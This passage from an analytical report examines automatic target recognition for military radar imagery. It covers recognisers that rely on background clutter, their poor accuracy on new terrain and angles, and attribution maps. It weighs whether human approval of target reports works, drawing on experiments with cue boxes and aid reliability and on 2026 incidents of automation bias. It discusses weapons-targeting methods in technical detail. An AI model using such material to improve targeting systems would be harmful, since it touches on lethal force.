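Each bracketed term is the gain from adding the clutter to the network's existing input. The weights average that gain over every possible order of adding the three regions.

Across eight networks, clutter accounted for 27 to 50 percent of the total contribution to the score. The network with the highest test accuracy, 98.2 percent, also depended most on clutter, and the vehicle contributed only 27 percent of its score. In another network, the vehicle's pixels lowered the score for the right answer for four of the ten vehicle types.

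The networks had picked up, among other things, the ratio between the brightness of the vehicle and that of the ground, which followed the same pattern across vehicle types in the training and test images. When Li and colleagues randomised this ratio, the clutter contributed less, but the larger networks still used the texture of the ground.

### New scenes and new angles

*ATRNet-STAR* introduced a larger image set of the same name to replace MSTAR. A drone collected images of 40 civilian vehicle types in five kinds of scene at four depression angles. *ATRNet-STAR* reports 194,324 images, but Shaya points out that each appears twice, in two coordinate systems, so about 97,000 are distinct. Liu and colleagues tested ten networks on the set. The table gives the best accuracy any of them reached on each test. Guessing at random among the 40 types would give 2.5 percent.

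| Difference between training and test images | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (random division of all images) | 96.4% |
| Another radar frequency band | 89.2% |
| Another polarisation (orientation of the radar wave) | 84.6% |
| Training at 15 degrees' depression, test at 30 to 60 | 43.1% |
| Training on sand and bare soil, test in city, factory and woodland | 33.6% |
| Training on headings from 0 to 60 degrees, test on the rest | 29.0% |

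Changing the radar's frequency or polarisation had a limited effect on accuracy, but changing the viewpoint or terrain cut it by more than half. The ranking of the networks also changed. SARATR-X had the highest accuracy on the random division, at 96.4 percent, but fell to 19.5 percent in new scenes. The network that did best in new scenes scored 89.1 percent on the random division, so a buyer who relied on the usual headline figure would have rejected it.

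Shaya then repeated the removal test on these images, training a separate network for each kind of input.

| What the network sees | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |

Removing the background improved the network's results in new scenes, which shows that what it had learned about the ground caused errors there. The network that scored 22.8 percent in new scenes scored 96.8 percent on unused images from its training scenes, so a shortage of training images does not explain the poor results.

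The background is only part of the explanation, though. Accuracy also fell for the networks given only the vehicle, from 94.7 percent in the training scenes to 30.8 percent in the new ones. Some ground remained visible in those images because the square Shaya kept was larger than most of the vehicles. But the vehicle's own radar image also changes with its surroundings. Liu and colleagues found that the shadows of buildings can hide a vehicle and that layover can make nearby trees appear to lean over it.

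Training on more radar images in advance did not solve the problem. SARATR-X had first learned general features from about 180,000 SAR images, but it relied on the background more than a network that had started from ordinary photographs. When the vehicle was removed from the images, SARATR-X was 4 to 6 percentage points more accurate than that network.

Shaya held the number of training images constant and varied the gap between the test depression angle and the nearest training angle. Average accuracy was 57 percent with a gap of 15 degrees, 39 percent with 30 and 26 percent with 45. Spreading the same number of images over more training angles did not help. One physical reason for such losses in accuracy is that a steeper depression angle shortens shadows and changes the bright points on the vehicle.

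Another experiment resembles the situation of an army that has good images of common vehicles but few of a rare one. Thirty of the 40 types had training images at both 15 and 60 degrees, and the other ten had them only at 15. In tests at 60 degrees, the network identified the ten types correctly 9.0 percent of the time. When no type had training images at 60 degrees, the figure was 22.4 percent. Adding 60-degree images of the thirty types made the other ten harder to recognise, apparently because the network had learned to treat anything seen from 60 degrees as one of the types it had been trained on at that angle. It labelled 89.5 percent of the images of the ten types as one of those thirty.

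Shaya calls these confident misidentifications, but the experiment counted the names the network gave and did not measure its confidence figures. The network also had to choose one of the 40 types, whereas SAIP could answer "unknown". None of these results gives the error rate of a military recogniser in service, which may have been trained on large collections of unpublished images. They do show that a recogniser can score highly on one collection and perform very poorly elsewhere.

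### What an attribution map shows

An analyst cannot tell from the network's label whether the network used the vehicle or the grass around it. Attribution maps are meant to show this by marking the pixels that most influenced the output. One method, occlusion, covers one small patch of the image at a time and records how the output changes. Others calculate how much a slight change in each pixel would change the output.

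Bauer and colleagues applied nine methods to their six networks, producing 54 maps per image. Most of the highlighted pixels lay on or near the vehicle. The occlusion maps highlighted the vehicle clearly, while some other methods scattered bright pixels over the scene. For one American cargo truck, all nine methods highlighted the same spot at the tip of the vehicle. These networks may show less sign of depending on the ground because they were trained on simulated images, whose backgrounds differ from those of measured images.

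Such maps can expose a faulty network. Shaya describes a 2018 study in which Heiligers and Huizing used one to examine a network that was 97.6 percent accurate on MSTAR, and found that the network relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicle types. That study assessed a network over many images, but an analyst has to judge one name on one image, and the maps are less suitable for that. Bauer and colleagues cite earlier work showing that maps for right and wrong answers can look much alike, so a bright patch on the vehicle does not mean that the name is correct.

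Many methods measure a pixel's influence on a network's output by comparing the pixel with black. Radar shadows are already black, so these methods assign them no influence even if the network used their shape.

Bauer and colleagues evaluated the maps on 400 images with several measures, such as whether hiding the highlighted pixels changed the network's answer. The results varied with the network and the measure, and no method was clearly the best. No analysts took part, so the study does not show whether a map helps anyone reject a wrong identification. Testing that would require analysts to work with and without maps, on images the network had identified correctly and on images it had misidentified. Both kinds of image are needed because a map that made every answer look well founded would increase compliance with wrong answers as well as correct ones.

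### The argument for human approval

The usual argument for having a person approve each report rests on four premises:

1. The recogniser makes mistakes.
2. The person can see a mistake in the image.
3. The person will look.
4. The person has the time and authority to object.

If any of these assumptions is false, the recogniser's mistakes will get past the check, even though someone may still approve every report and be formally responsible for it.

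### Whether there are enough mistakes to catch

The benchmark results leave little doubt that recognisers make mistakes. The objection is that people make them too, and a reviewer who overturns correct reports may do more harm than good. Suppose that a recogniser answering "target" or "no target" is wrong in a share e of cases, and that the reviewer corrects a share q of its wrong answers but also overturns a share w of its right ones. The error rate after review is

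e(1 − q) + (1 − e)w

A hypothetical reviewer corrects 60 percent of a recogniser's wrong answers and overturns 2 percent of its right ones. If the recogniser is wrong in 20 percent of cases, the review reduces the error rate to 9.6 percent. If it is wrong in only 1 percent, the review raises the error rate to 2.4 percent. This reviewer reduces errors only when the recogniser is wrong more than about 3 percent of the time. Similarly, Douer and Meyer's weaker participants would have done better to copy the aid.

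The reply is that nobody at the workstation can assume an error rate of 1 percent, because the terrain, angle or vehicle may be new to the recogniser. Review is most useful in those conditions. The objection still applies to routine imagery of familiar places, where an organisation would need to measure its reviewers' mistakes as well as the software's before it could say that review helps.

### Whether the mistake is visible

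According to *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026), only a well-trained and experienced eye can pick out the subtle differences between such images. Even a trained eye may not be enough at coarse resolution, where only a few cells distinguished See and colleagues' Scud launcher from its confuser. When the recogniser misidentifies a target, a person checking its answer against the image works from the same pixels and may make the same mistake.

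Defenders of human review can reply that the analyst also knows things the image does not show, such as what was at the site last week, what other sensors have recorded and which vehicles normally travel together. This knowledge makes some mistakes much easier to spot than others. An analyst will readily reject a tank that the software has placed in the middle of a lake, but will find it much harder to reject a truck labelled as a launcher on a road that launchers use.

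The collection angle can also serve as a warning to the analyst. The radar's operators always know this angle, so Shaya proposes calculating, for each candidate vehicle type, the gap between it and the nearest angle in the reference library. If the gap is large, the decision goes to an analyst, who therefore sees the cases where the software is weakest. But unless a reference image from that angle exists outside the library, the analyst will not have one either, and so may be no better able to name the vehicle.

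Sometimes no inspection of the target image would be enough. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile struck an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168 deaths. The school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval installation and had been inside its perimeter until a wall went up sometime between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had a website and was active on social media, so information identifying it was available, though not necessarily in an image of the building.

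US military investigators said that American forces probably carried out the strike, but the Pentagon has not published their findings. In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) attributes the strike to outdated data, which was probably in the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's AI command-and-control software. How much AI contributed to the choice of target is still unclear, and radar imagery is not known to have played a part.

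### Whether the person looks

A reviewer who could see a mistake may still not check for it. Defense One (2026) describes January 2026 research at Wharton in which people using language models spent less and less time examining the answers and followed the AI even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". Keating cites an account by the Israeli magazine *+972* of Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza to identify Hamas targets. Personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for its decisions, although Lavender was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time.

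Neither case is known to have involved radar imagery. An analyst who receives a mark on a radar image has the evidence on the same screen, whereas a chatbot's user may have to search for the evidence behind a finished argument. This should make the analyst's check easier. The experiments in which people received wrong cues on images are a better guide to whether it does.

An incident in 2026 shows how a mistake can get past several people. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran, saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst in a special operations command had given a chatbot details from the ship's manifest, other open-source material and secret signals intelligence.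 According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, which summarises CNN's reporting, the chatbot misidentified the cargo, and the analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely and found the error. No account of the incident mentions radar imagery.

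Keating calls the episode a textbook example of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated information too much and to overlook problems that the system has not flagged. That may be right, but the public accounts do not establish whether the analyst skipped the checks or made them and missed the mistake. It is clearer what went wrong for the people who received the report, who treated it as ordinary intelligence and apparently did not know that a chatbot had helped produce it. The same thing could happen in radar work if a commander received a vehicle's name without the image or any sign that software had supplied the name. Each additional reader would seem to be another check, although none of them had seen the evidence.

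The incident also supports the case for human review, since people found the mistake, though very late, and stopped the operation. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that some intelligence officials told CNN the rapid adoption of AI pressures analysts to produce reports faster. One source said that similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies.

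Analysts with little time might reasonably look hardest where the software is least reliable. This works for known weaknesses, such as a large gap in angle, but less well if the mistakes are erratic. Joseph Chapa, a former US officer who studies military ethics, told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that statistical AI systems can give very different outputs after relatively small changes in their inputs. If a recogniser behaves this way, an analyst's past experience with it may be a poor guide to which of its next reports need checking.

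### Whether there is time and authority to object

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing on AI in the military dealt mainly with time and authority. Military Times reported that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told members that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She doubted that one person supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and intervene before it did harm. She also said that AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. The reported testimony was about AI in targeting generally, not radar imagery.

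War on the Rocks calculates that a thousand strikes in 24 hours, the widely quoted pace of the American campaign in Iran, leaves about 86 seconds for each decision. That is less than the two minutes that SAIP's designers allowed for a scene. The calculation assumes that the military makes its decisions one after another. If ten teams worked in parallel, each would have more than 14 minutes per strike, and planners may have examined many of the targets before the first day. The figure therefore does not measure how long anyone spent on a target, but it does show how many reviewers a force would need to keep the time per decision constant as software proposes more targets.

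The article accepts that existing review cannot keep up, and argues for redesigning it rather than abandoning it. Allied governments would first agree which judgments must remain human. AI could then help the reviewers, for instance by challenging each proposed target on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. The article partly concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved. The reviewer would also have to decide how far to trust the second system. For radar images, a simpler version would be software that flags unfamiliar angles and terrain, so that the reviewer could spend longer on those reports.

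A 2023 US Defense Department directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels" of human judgment over the use of force. The directive does not single out radar imagery, and the word "appropriate" leaves open how much time and information that judgment needs. The witnesses were concerned not only about weapons but also about software that only recommends targets, which includes a radar recogniser that sends target names to an analyst.

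A human check depends on the reviewer's authority as well as on time. The officials who examined the report on the Chinese ship evidently had enough authority to halt an operation with aircraft already in the air. A junior analyst with doubts about a launcher may have less. The hearing opened with a case from Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004. Nick Ellison, an Army squad leader, met two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He saw panic in one man's face and ordered the soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison was there and in command, whereas an analyst who reviews radar images generally has to persuade somebody else.

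Trials with serving soldiers could show whether reviewers have what they need. The US Army's C5ISR Center, which develops sensors and communications, has tested its aided target recognition software for drones with an operational unit and used the soldiers' comments to adapt it. A live flight test is planned at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, according to ExecutiveGov. The published description does not identify the sensor, so the trial may not have used radar imagery, and it gives no figures for accuracy or how often soldiers rejected a wrong suggestion. Mysyshyn told the hearing that tests of such systems should include realistic time pressure and establish whether operators can interrupt the systems. Soldiers' comments can help improve a display, but testing their review also requires inserting deliberate errors and counting how many they stop.

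Records from real operations could supply similar evidence. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace urged the Pentagon to review its strikes and determine whether AI-assisted systems had correctly identified the intended targets. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed adding AI's role to the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties. The law requiring those reports does not specifically require the department to say whether AI contributed to an incident.

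## What marking possible targets does to accuracy, speed and confidence

Marking possible targets in a radar image tends to make people more confident, but not always more accurate. In a 1997 US Air Force experiment with real radar images, people found a missile launcher equally often with and without marks. Several earlier studies had reported clear gains, mostly with software that made few false marks. How much marks can help depends primarily on how well people search without them.

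### Searching without an aid

*Effects of TEL Confusers on Operator Target Acquisition Performance with SAR Imagery* (See, Schneider and Kuperman, 1998) measured operators' unaided performance on simulated images. The ten operators were nine airmen and one civilian, including pilots, weapons system operators and radar navigators. Two worked with SAR images in their current jobs and four others had used them in flight.

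Each operator viewed 312 images five times, or 1,560 in all, half at a resolution of 2 feet and half at 4 feet. The scenes contained 15, 45 or 135 trees. A Scud launcher appeared in 77 percent of the images, alone or with up to three M-548s. The M-548 is a tracked American cargo carrier that developers of recognition software use as a confuser, a vehicle that could be mistaken for the launcher. Operators decided whether the launcher was present, said how sure they were and, if they thought it was, clicked on it. An answer counted as a hit only if the click was in the right place.

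The operators found 93 percent of the launchers with a false-alarm rate of 4 percent (d′ = 3.4), so an aid could hardly have raised accuracy on these images. Hits took 3.2 seconds on average and correct rejections took 4.1. The operators improved with practice, finding 90 percent of launchers in the first round and 99 percent in the fifth. The coarser resolution made them slower and less confident, but no less accurate.

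Operators rarely mistook an M-548 for a launcher. When they reported a launcher, they clicked on the launcher 99.3 percent of the time and on an M-548 only 0.5 percent of the time. Two or three M-548s in a scene slowed them by about 0.3 seconds, perhaps only because there were more objects to look at.

Size is one reason. The M-548 is 5.9 metres long, less than half the length of the launcher. See, Schneider and Kuperman quote a formula that Greening published in 1974 for the average time it takes to find a target among identical objects that differ from it only in size:

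t ∝ 1 / (d_B − d_T)²

Here d_T is the apparent size of the target and d_B is the apparent size of the other objects. The German truck from the Florida test flights is about 9 metres long. By this formula, finding the launcher among these trucks would take about three times as long as finding it among M-548s.

The two vehicles also have different features. The launcher has wheels and carries a missile, while the M-548 has tracks, a cargo bed and a machine gun that left a visible "tail" in its radar image. In a 1997 study by O'Kane and colleagues, 18 tank gunners named vehicles in thermal images. The more such features separated two vehicles, the less often the gunners confused them (correlation −0.88).

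These differences were harder to see when the launcher faced directly toward or away from the radar. At those angles, operators needed 3.6 to 3.9 seconds for a hit, compared with 2.7 to 2.8 seconds at other angles. Their confidence also fell from at least 2.6 to 1.8 or 1.9 on a three-point scale.

Results on real images are lower. In a 1996 study with images from the Florida flights, Davis and colleagues found that people detected the launcher 94 percent of the time at a resolution of 4 feet and 87 percent at 8.5 feet. These figures overstate accuracy, because a report of a launcher counted as correct even if the person then pointed to the wrong object. When See and colleagues asked people to point to the launcher in the 4-foot images, the unaided success rate was 79 percent overall and 63 percent among scattered pines and scrub, which left plenty of room for improvement with an aid.

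### Four boxes on every image

The 12 people in that 1997 experiment were volunteers from Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio. None had used radar operationally, although nine had taken part in earlier experiments with SAR images. Each saw 180 images with boxes and the same 180 without, in separate blocks, and the researchers balanced their order across the group.

Every image contained the launcher, the German truck and a communications van, generally within 150 feet of one another. The observers knew the launcher was always present. They had to click on it and rate their confidence from 1 to 6. A click counted as correct if it fell within 10 pixels of the launcher's centre, which was roughly the launcher's length.

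In the aided block, white boxes surrounded the four objects that the detector ranked highest in each image. In a third of the images, none of the boxes was on a vehicle. In another third, the launcher and the truck had boxes, and in the rest all three vehicles did. The launcher had a box in 67 percent of the images, but only 120 of the 720 boxes, or one in six, were on it. Observers could switch the boxes off, and they could click on an object without one.

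The table compares the two blocks. Times are for correct answers only.

| Site | Correct, without and with boxes | Seconds, without and with boxes | Confidence, without and with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 95%, 94% | 3.2, 4.3 | 5.1, 5.0 |
| Road beside trees | 80%, 83% | 4.8, 4.6 | 4.2, 4.5 |
| Scattered pines and scrub | 63%, 62% | 8.4, 7.6 | 3.1, 3.8 |
| All | 79%, 79% | 5.4, 5.5 | 4.1, 4.4 |

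The boxes had no measurable effect on accuracy overall. Sensitivity (d′) was 1.8 in both blocks, calculated by treating each answer as a choice among the three vehicles. The d′ of 1.0 in scrub probably somewhat understates how well people told objects apart, because there they could also mistake a tree for the launcher.

Nearly everyone could find the launcher on open ground unaided. Answers there took about a second longer with boxes, plausibly because people looked at the boxes before answering.

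Average confidence rose from 4.1 to 4.4, a statistically significant increase. The rise was largest in scrub, where confidence went up by 0.7 points but accuracy did not change. See and colleagues suggest that the boxes seemed to confirm what observers already thought. They count the added confidence as a benefit because they consider a confident operator preferable to an equally accurate one who lacks confidence.

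Someone who receives a report may use the analyst's confidence to decide whether to look for more evidence. If boxes around possible targets raise confidence without raising accuracy, the same confidence rating is weaker evidence that the analyst is right. Users' approval is also weak evidence that the boxes improve accuracy. *A Human Factors Evaluation of ESAR/ATR Integration for the Theater Missile Defense* (Riegler, Stewart and colleagues, 1998) reports that four crew members who tried cue boxes in flight rated them as useful, but the ratings do not show whether the crew members found more launchers.

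### Whether false boxes did harm

See and colleagues then divided the aided images by where the boxes had fallen. This table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Site | No boxes | Boxes on no vehicle | Boxes on launcher and truck | Boxes on all three vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 95 | 100 | 95 | 86 |
| Road beside trees | 80 | 61 | 91 | 96 |
| Scattered pines and scrub | 63 | 51 | 53 | 82 |
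| All | 79 | 71 | 80 | 88 |

See and colleagues conclude that an unreliable aid can be worse than none, and the bottom row seems to support this. People did worse with only false boxes than with no aid, and better with boxes on all three vehicles. Both differences were statistically significant, although the false boxes did not significantly lower d′. Response times also seem to support the conclusion. In scrub, a correct answer took 14.5 seconds when every box was false, compared with 8.6 without boxes. The unaided figure differs slightly from the one in the first table because this analysis appears to leave out one observer, probably someone who never found the launcher under one of the conditions.

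The top row does not fit. On open ground, observers always found the launcher when all the boxes were false, but missed it 14 percent of the time when all three vehicles had boxes. It is hard to see why a box on the launcher would make it harder to find than boxes on empty ground.

A likelier explanation is that the columns compare different images. The detector placed boxes by ranking the brightest objects against their surroundings, so the images with false boxes were not a random selection. The detector would tend to miss all three vehicles in images where trees returned stronger echoes than the vehicles did, and people would struggle with those images too. The "no boxes" column, however, averages all the images, easy and hard.

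The averages support this explanation. If the boxes had no effect on accuracy and the images differed only in difficulty, the average of the three aided columns should match the unaided figure at each site. The aided averages are 94, 83 and 62 percent, and the unaided figures are 95, 80 and 63 percent. The same pattern could arise if true boxes raised accuracy as much as false boxes lowered it, but the two effects would have to cancel at all three sites.

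The odd results on open ground may come from only a few images. The researchers had 87 originals and made mirror images of eleven, so many pictures must have appeared more than once in a block of 180. Each combination of site and boxes had only 20 trials, so one trial was worth 5 percentage points. Observers' scores in the 86 percent group had a standard deviation of only 3 points, as would be expected if the same two or three pictures misled nearly everyone.

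Each observer also saw the 60 falsely marked images without boxes in the unaided block, so the researchers could have run a better test by comparing performance on the same images with and without the boxes. Until someone makes that comparison, the fall from 79 to 71 percent and the rise from 8.6 to 14.5 seconds are weak evidence that false boxes harm a search.

The confidence ratings by type of box have the same limitation, but the contrast between false boxes and boxes on vehicles is still informative. Observers' confidence averaged 4.1 with no boxes, and boxes on two or three vehicles raised it to 4.7. False boxes did not raise it; the average with them was 3.9, which was not significantly different from the average with no boxes.

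In scrub, though, confidence rose without a similar rise in accuracy. People were right 51 percent of the time, with a confidence of 2.5, when all the boxes were false, and 53 percent of the time, with a confidence of 4.3, when the launcher and the truck had boxes. The boxes may have helped them find the group of vehicles without helping them tell the launcher from its confuser. Guessing between two marked vehicles would give 50 percent accuracy. An analyst in this position would be correctly confident that the box contains a military vehicle but would often report the wrong one.

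In scrub, accuracy reached 82 percent when all three vehicles had boxes. See and colleagues suggest that observers trusted the software more when it marked vehicles instead of trees. The layout of the boxes may also have helped. The instructions described the target group as three bright objects close together, so three neighbouring boxes and a fourth elsewhere showed observers where to look. They then only had to pick the longest vehicle. Software could give the same help by marking the group as a whole.

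None of these figures measures compliance. See and colleagues counted correct answers, but not how often a wrong answer fell inside a false box. Observers also could not answer "no target", so the experiment could not show whether a mark made them more willing to report one.

### How many false marks are too many

See and colleagues chose four boxes because they believed that people would not tolerate more than four false alarms per image. They read earlier work as showing that aids improve accuracy if they find at least 70 percent of targets and make four or fewer false alarms. By that standard, the 1997 aid failed because its hit rate was only 67 percent. The studies behind the limit support a limit below four, and some did not measure accuracy.

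Fulkerson (1980) asked people to find missile sites, depots, convoys and armoured battalions in SAR images. The software always marked the true target, along with one, four or eight false ones. Only the version with one false mark produced significantly better performance than no marks. Performance did not differ significantly between one and four false marks, so Fulkerson concluded that up to four false marks were acceptable.

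That inference is weak, because the version with four false marks had not been shown to beat unaided search, and failing to find a difference between two versions does not mean that they work equally well. In a questionnaire, participants said that more than four false marks distracted them and that too few were disconcerting, but these answers reflect their comfort rather than their performance.

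Jauer and colleagues (1986) recommended a stricter limit of one false mark per image, based on a simulation. Without automatic marks, operators designated the right target in a SAR image with a probability of 0.67. With automatic marks, the probability was 0.93 when none were false, 0.90 with one false mark per image and 0.67 with three. Since three false marks removed the benefit, the study does not support a limit of four. The radar systems also differed in resolution, so better images may account for part of the gain over unaided search.

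In *User acceptance of intelligent avionics*, Becker, Hayes and Gorman (1991) asked participants to rate the tactical value, out of 100, of 16 imaginary recognition systems that marked possible targets in infrared images. The systems found between 30 and 90 percent of targets. Participants looked at 30 images from each system before rating it, and could then compare the marks with the real locations of the targets. No system scored above about 60. Only two scored above 50, and both found at least 70 percent of targets with no more than one false mark per image. A second experiment reduced false marks further, but the ratings did not improve. At that point, users valued a higher hit rate more than fewer false marks.

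Two experiments by Entin and colleagues were more favourable to imperfect aids. Participants searched noisy scenes of seven to ten black silhouettes, about half of them targets. The aid marked 90 percent of the targets and either 10 or 40 percent of the other objects. At the higher rate, a scene contained up to two false marks on average. In the 1996 experiment, participants did better with either version than without an aid, and best with the more accurate one.

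Base rates help explain why false marks did so little harm there. Half the objects were targets, and 69 percent of the less accurate aid's marks were correct. In the 1997 radar experiment, only one box in six was on the launcher.

Extra information from an aid helped only when it was accurate. One version in the 1996 experiment listed the three vehicle types that best matched each marked object. That version gave the best results of any when the aid was accurate and the worst when it was not. In the 1997 follow-up, Entin and Entin gave participants the closest match and a confidence rating. Accuracy rose again, but decisions took about 25 percent longer, possibly because participants needed time to call up the information.

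Aids also saved little time in experiments on identifying ships in infrared images. Kibbe and Weisgerber (1991) gave people two to eight seconds to identify a ship as one of seven classes, with an aid whose suggestion was right 50, 70 or 90 percent of the time. The 70 and 90 percent aids significantly improved accuracy. Even the best aid saved only about 0.3 seconds compared with no aid, not a significant difference. Adams (1991), using similar images, found that accuracy improved most when the aid was highly accurate and the image was badly distorted.

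Taken together, the radar studies suggest that marking targets can still bring a real gain with one false mark per image, but the evidence that it can with three or four is poor. The number of false marks per image also means little without the area the image covers, so a limit for one display cannot simply be applied to another. The 1997 images showed ground about 0.6 kilometres across, so four false marks amounted to about 11 per square kilometre, while four in a SAIP scene of 10 square kilometres would be 0.4.

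The objects that are falsely marked also matter. In the 1997 experiment, every image with boxes on two or three vehicles had exactly three boxes that were not on the launcher. Accuracy was 80 percent for the images with two boxed vehicles and 88 percent for those with three. Differences between the images may again explain some of this gap. But an analyst can infer from a box on a support vehicle that the launcher may be nearby, and a count of false marks doesn't separate such boxes from those on pine trees.

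A limit based on images that always contain a target may also be far too high for a real search. If only one image in 100 contains a launcher, an aid that makes one false mark per image meets even the strictest proposed limit, but fewer than one in 100 of its marks would be right. Analysts can allow for these odds only if they know them, and Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2007) advise developers to give analysts valid assessments of an aid's reliability.

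### When marks draw attention from the rest of the image

Even correct marks can do harm by causing attentional tunnelling, in which a person concentrates on part of a display and neglects the rest. Research on medical software that marks suspicious areas in scans suggests that conspicuous marks draw so much attention to the marked targets that people miss unmarked ones.

Tunnelling differs from compliance, because an analyst may correctly reject every false box and still overlook a launcher outside the boxes. It also differs from deliberate reliance on the aid, in which an analyst may decide that unmarked ground is not worth searching. When attention has tunnelled, the analyst may intend to search all of that ground and believe they have.

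The 1997 results are ambiguous on this point. When all the boxes were false, any observer who found the launcher had looked outside them, and in scrub this took a long time. The response times leave out observers who answered wrongly, who may have chosen a box within seconds. Individual scores in this condition averaged 51 percent with a standard deviation of 29 points, so some people may have searched outside the boxes much more successfully than others. Observers' low average confidence suggests that few were sure of what they had clicked on.

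The task also protected observers from tunnelling, because they knew that every image contained a launcher. If none of the four boxes looked right, they had to keep searching. An analyst who rejects all the marks in an ordinary scene does not know whether it contains a target, and may reasonably conclude that it is empty. Because each image contained only one launcher, the experiment also could not show whether finding a marked target makes people stop searching before they find an unmarked one. This matters when software such as SAIP leaves one target in five unmarked.

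A direct test would show people images containing two launchers, with only one marked, and compare how often they find the other with how often they find it in the same images without marks. If people found the second launcher less often when the first was marked, an overall accuracy score might not show the loss, because the gain on marked targets could outweigh it.

Changing the appearance of the marks might reduce the problem. Kneusel and Mozer (2016), in *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting*, report that experts typically reject boxes drawn around likely targets. For satellite and medical images, they propose highlighting regions more or less strongly according to the software's confidence. A weak candidate would then attract less attention than a strong one, whereas the 1997 display gave all four candidates the same white box. Graded highlighting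 could still draw attention away from a launcher that the software had missed altogether, because that part of the image would stand out least.

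## What happens when analysts are told how reliable the aid is

Only one experiment has tested this with serving radar analysts. They reported more targets when told that an aid was reliable and fewer when told that it was not. Correct and false reports rose and fell together, and there is no clear evidence that the analysts became better at telling targets from other objects. Two later experiments used sonar images. In one, people who knew about an aid's errors trusted it more than people who did not, but they were no better at detection.

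### Twelve radar analysts and three levels of reliability

In *The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System* (2007), Setter and colleagues let 12 expert SAR analysts from the Israeli Air Force report any number of targets in each image, whereas the observers in See and colleagues' 1997 experiment had to pick out one launcher in every image. The researchers planted objects from the MSTAR dataset in background images and arranged the targets according to common combat doctrine. Each image contained 10 to 18 objects, some targets and the rest distractors. The analysts clicked on every object they took for a target and then moved on to the next image.

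Each analyst completed six blocks of 12 images. In three blocks, red rectangles marked some of the objects, and the researchers told the analysts that the rectangles were 80, 50 or 33 percent reliable. Reliability means the share of rectangles that were on real targets, so it already allows for the base rate. The other three blocks used mirror images of the first three, without rectangles. The researchers compared each aided block with its mirrored version so that differences in image difficulty would not distort the result.

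The table gives the average rates, along with the c and d′ that follow from them.

| Stated reliability | Targets marked, without and with aid | Distractors marked, without and with aid | c, without and with aid | d′, without and with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 57.6%, 71.0% | 17.7%, 27.3% | 0.37, 0.03 | 1.12, 1.16 |
| 50% | 69.1%, 68.6% | 23.6%, 23.3% | 0.11, 0.12 | 1.22, 1.21 |
| 33% | 65.9%, 52.4% | 25.8%, 20.8% | 0.12, 0.38 | 1.06, 0.87 |

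In the unaided block that went with the 80 percent aid, z(0.576) is 0.19 and z(0.177) is −0.93, so

c = −½(0.19 − 0.93) = 0.37

With the aid, z(0.71) is 0.55 and z(0.273) is −0.60, which gives a c of 0.03. The analysts went from fairly strict to almost neutral. The 33 percent aid made them stricter, raising c from 0.12 to 0.38, and the 50 percent aid barely changed c.

A shift in criterion alone would account for the result with the 80 percent aid. If sensitivity had stayed at d′ = 1.12 and the criterion had moved to c = 0.03, the analysts would have marked 70 percent of targets and 28 percent of distractors, which is almost exactly what they did.

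Whether the change is worthwhile depends on the number of distractors. With the 80 percent aid, analysts found 13 more of every 100 targets. With 100 distractors for those 100 targets, they would also make about 10 more false reports. With 1,000 distractors, they would make 96 more, or seven for each extra target found. With the 33 percent aid, they missed 13 or 14 more of every 100 targets. If there were equal numbers of targets and distractors, they would make only five fewer false reports, so they would have done better without the aid unless a false report was nearly three times as bad as a missed target.

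The size of the shift with the 80 percent aid is less certain than its direction. Analysts were much stricter in the unaided block paired with that aid (0.37) than in the other two unaided blocks (0.11 and 0.12). If unusual images caused this, comparing the paired blocks is the right way to allow for it. But aided and unaided blocks alternated, so experience with an aid could also have affected how analysts worked without one. If the baseline is instead the average of all three unaided blocks (0.20), analysts relaxed their criterion by 0.17 rather than 0.34 with the 80 percent aid, and tightened it by 0.18 rather than 0.26 with the 33 percent aid.

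The evidence is also stronger for hits than for false alarms. The effect on hits differed significantly between all three reliability levels, but the effect on false alarms differed significantly only between the 80 and 33 percent aids. The paper reports 107 degrees of freedom for these tests, but its p-values fit 22, the number expected from 12 people and three conditions. With 22 degrees of freedom, the overall effect on false alarms has a p-value of 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 limit for significance.

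### Whether the analysts got better at telling targets apart

Setter and colleagues concluded that the aid affected the analysts' criterion and not their ability, but their figures for d′ do not settle this. For the 80 percent aid, their table lists a d′ of 1.789 with rectangles and 1.581 without, but gives the difference as −0.208. Subtracting the unaided figure from the aided one, as the table does for hits and false alarms, would give +0.208. The signs in the other two rows are also reversed.

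There are two simple explanations. The researchers may have subtracted the wrong way round, in which case d′ rose by 0.25 with the 33 percent aid. Or the two column headings may have been swapped, in which case it fell by 0.25. The average rates weakly favour a swap, since they imply a fall from 1.06 to 0.87 with that aid. (The printed values of d′ are all higher than those calculated from the average rates, probably because averaging the rates of people with different criteria makes them look less sensitive than they are.)

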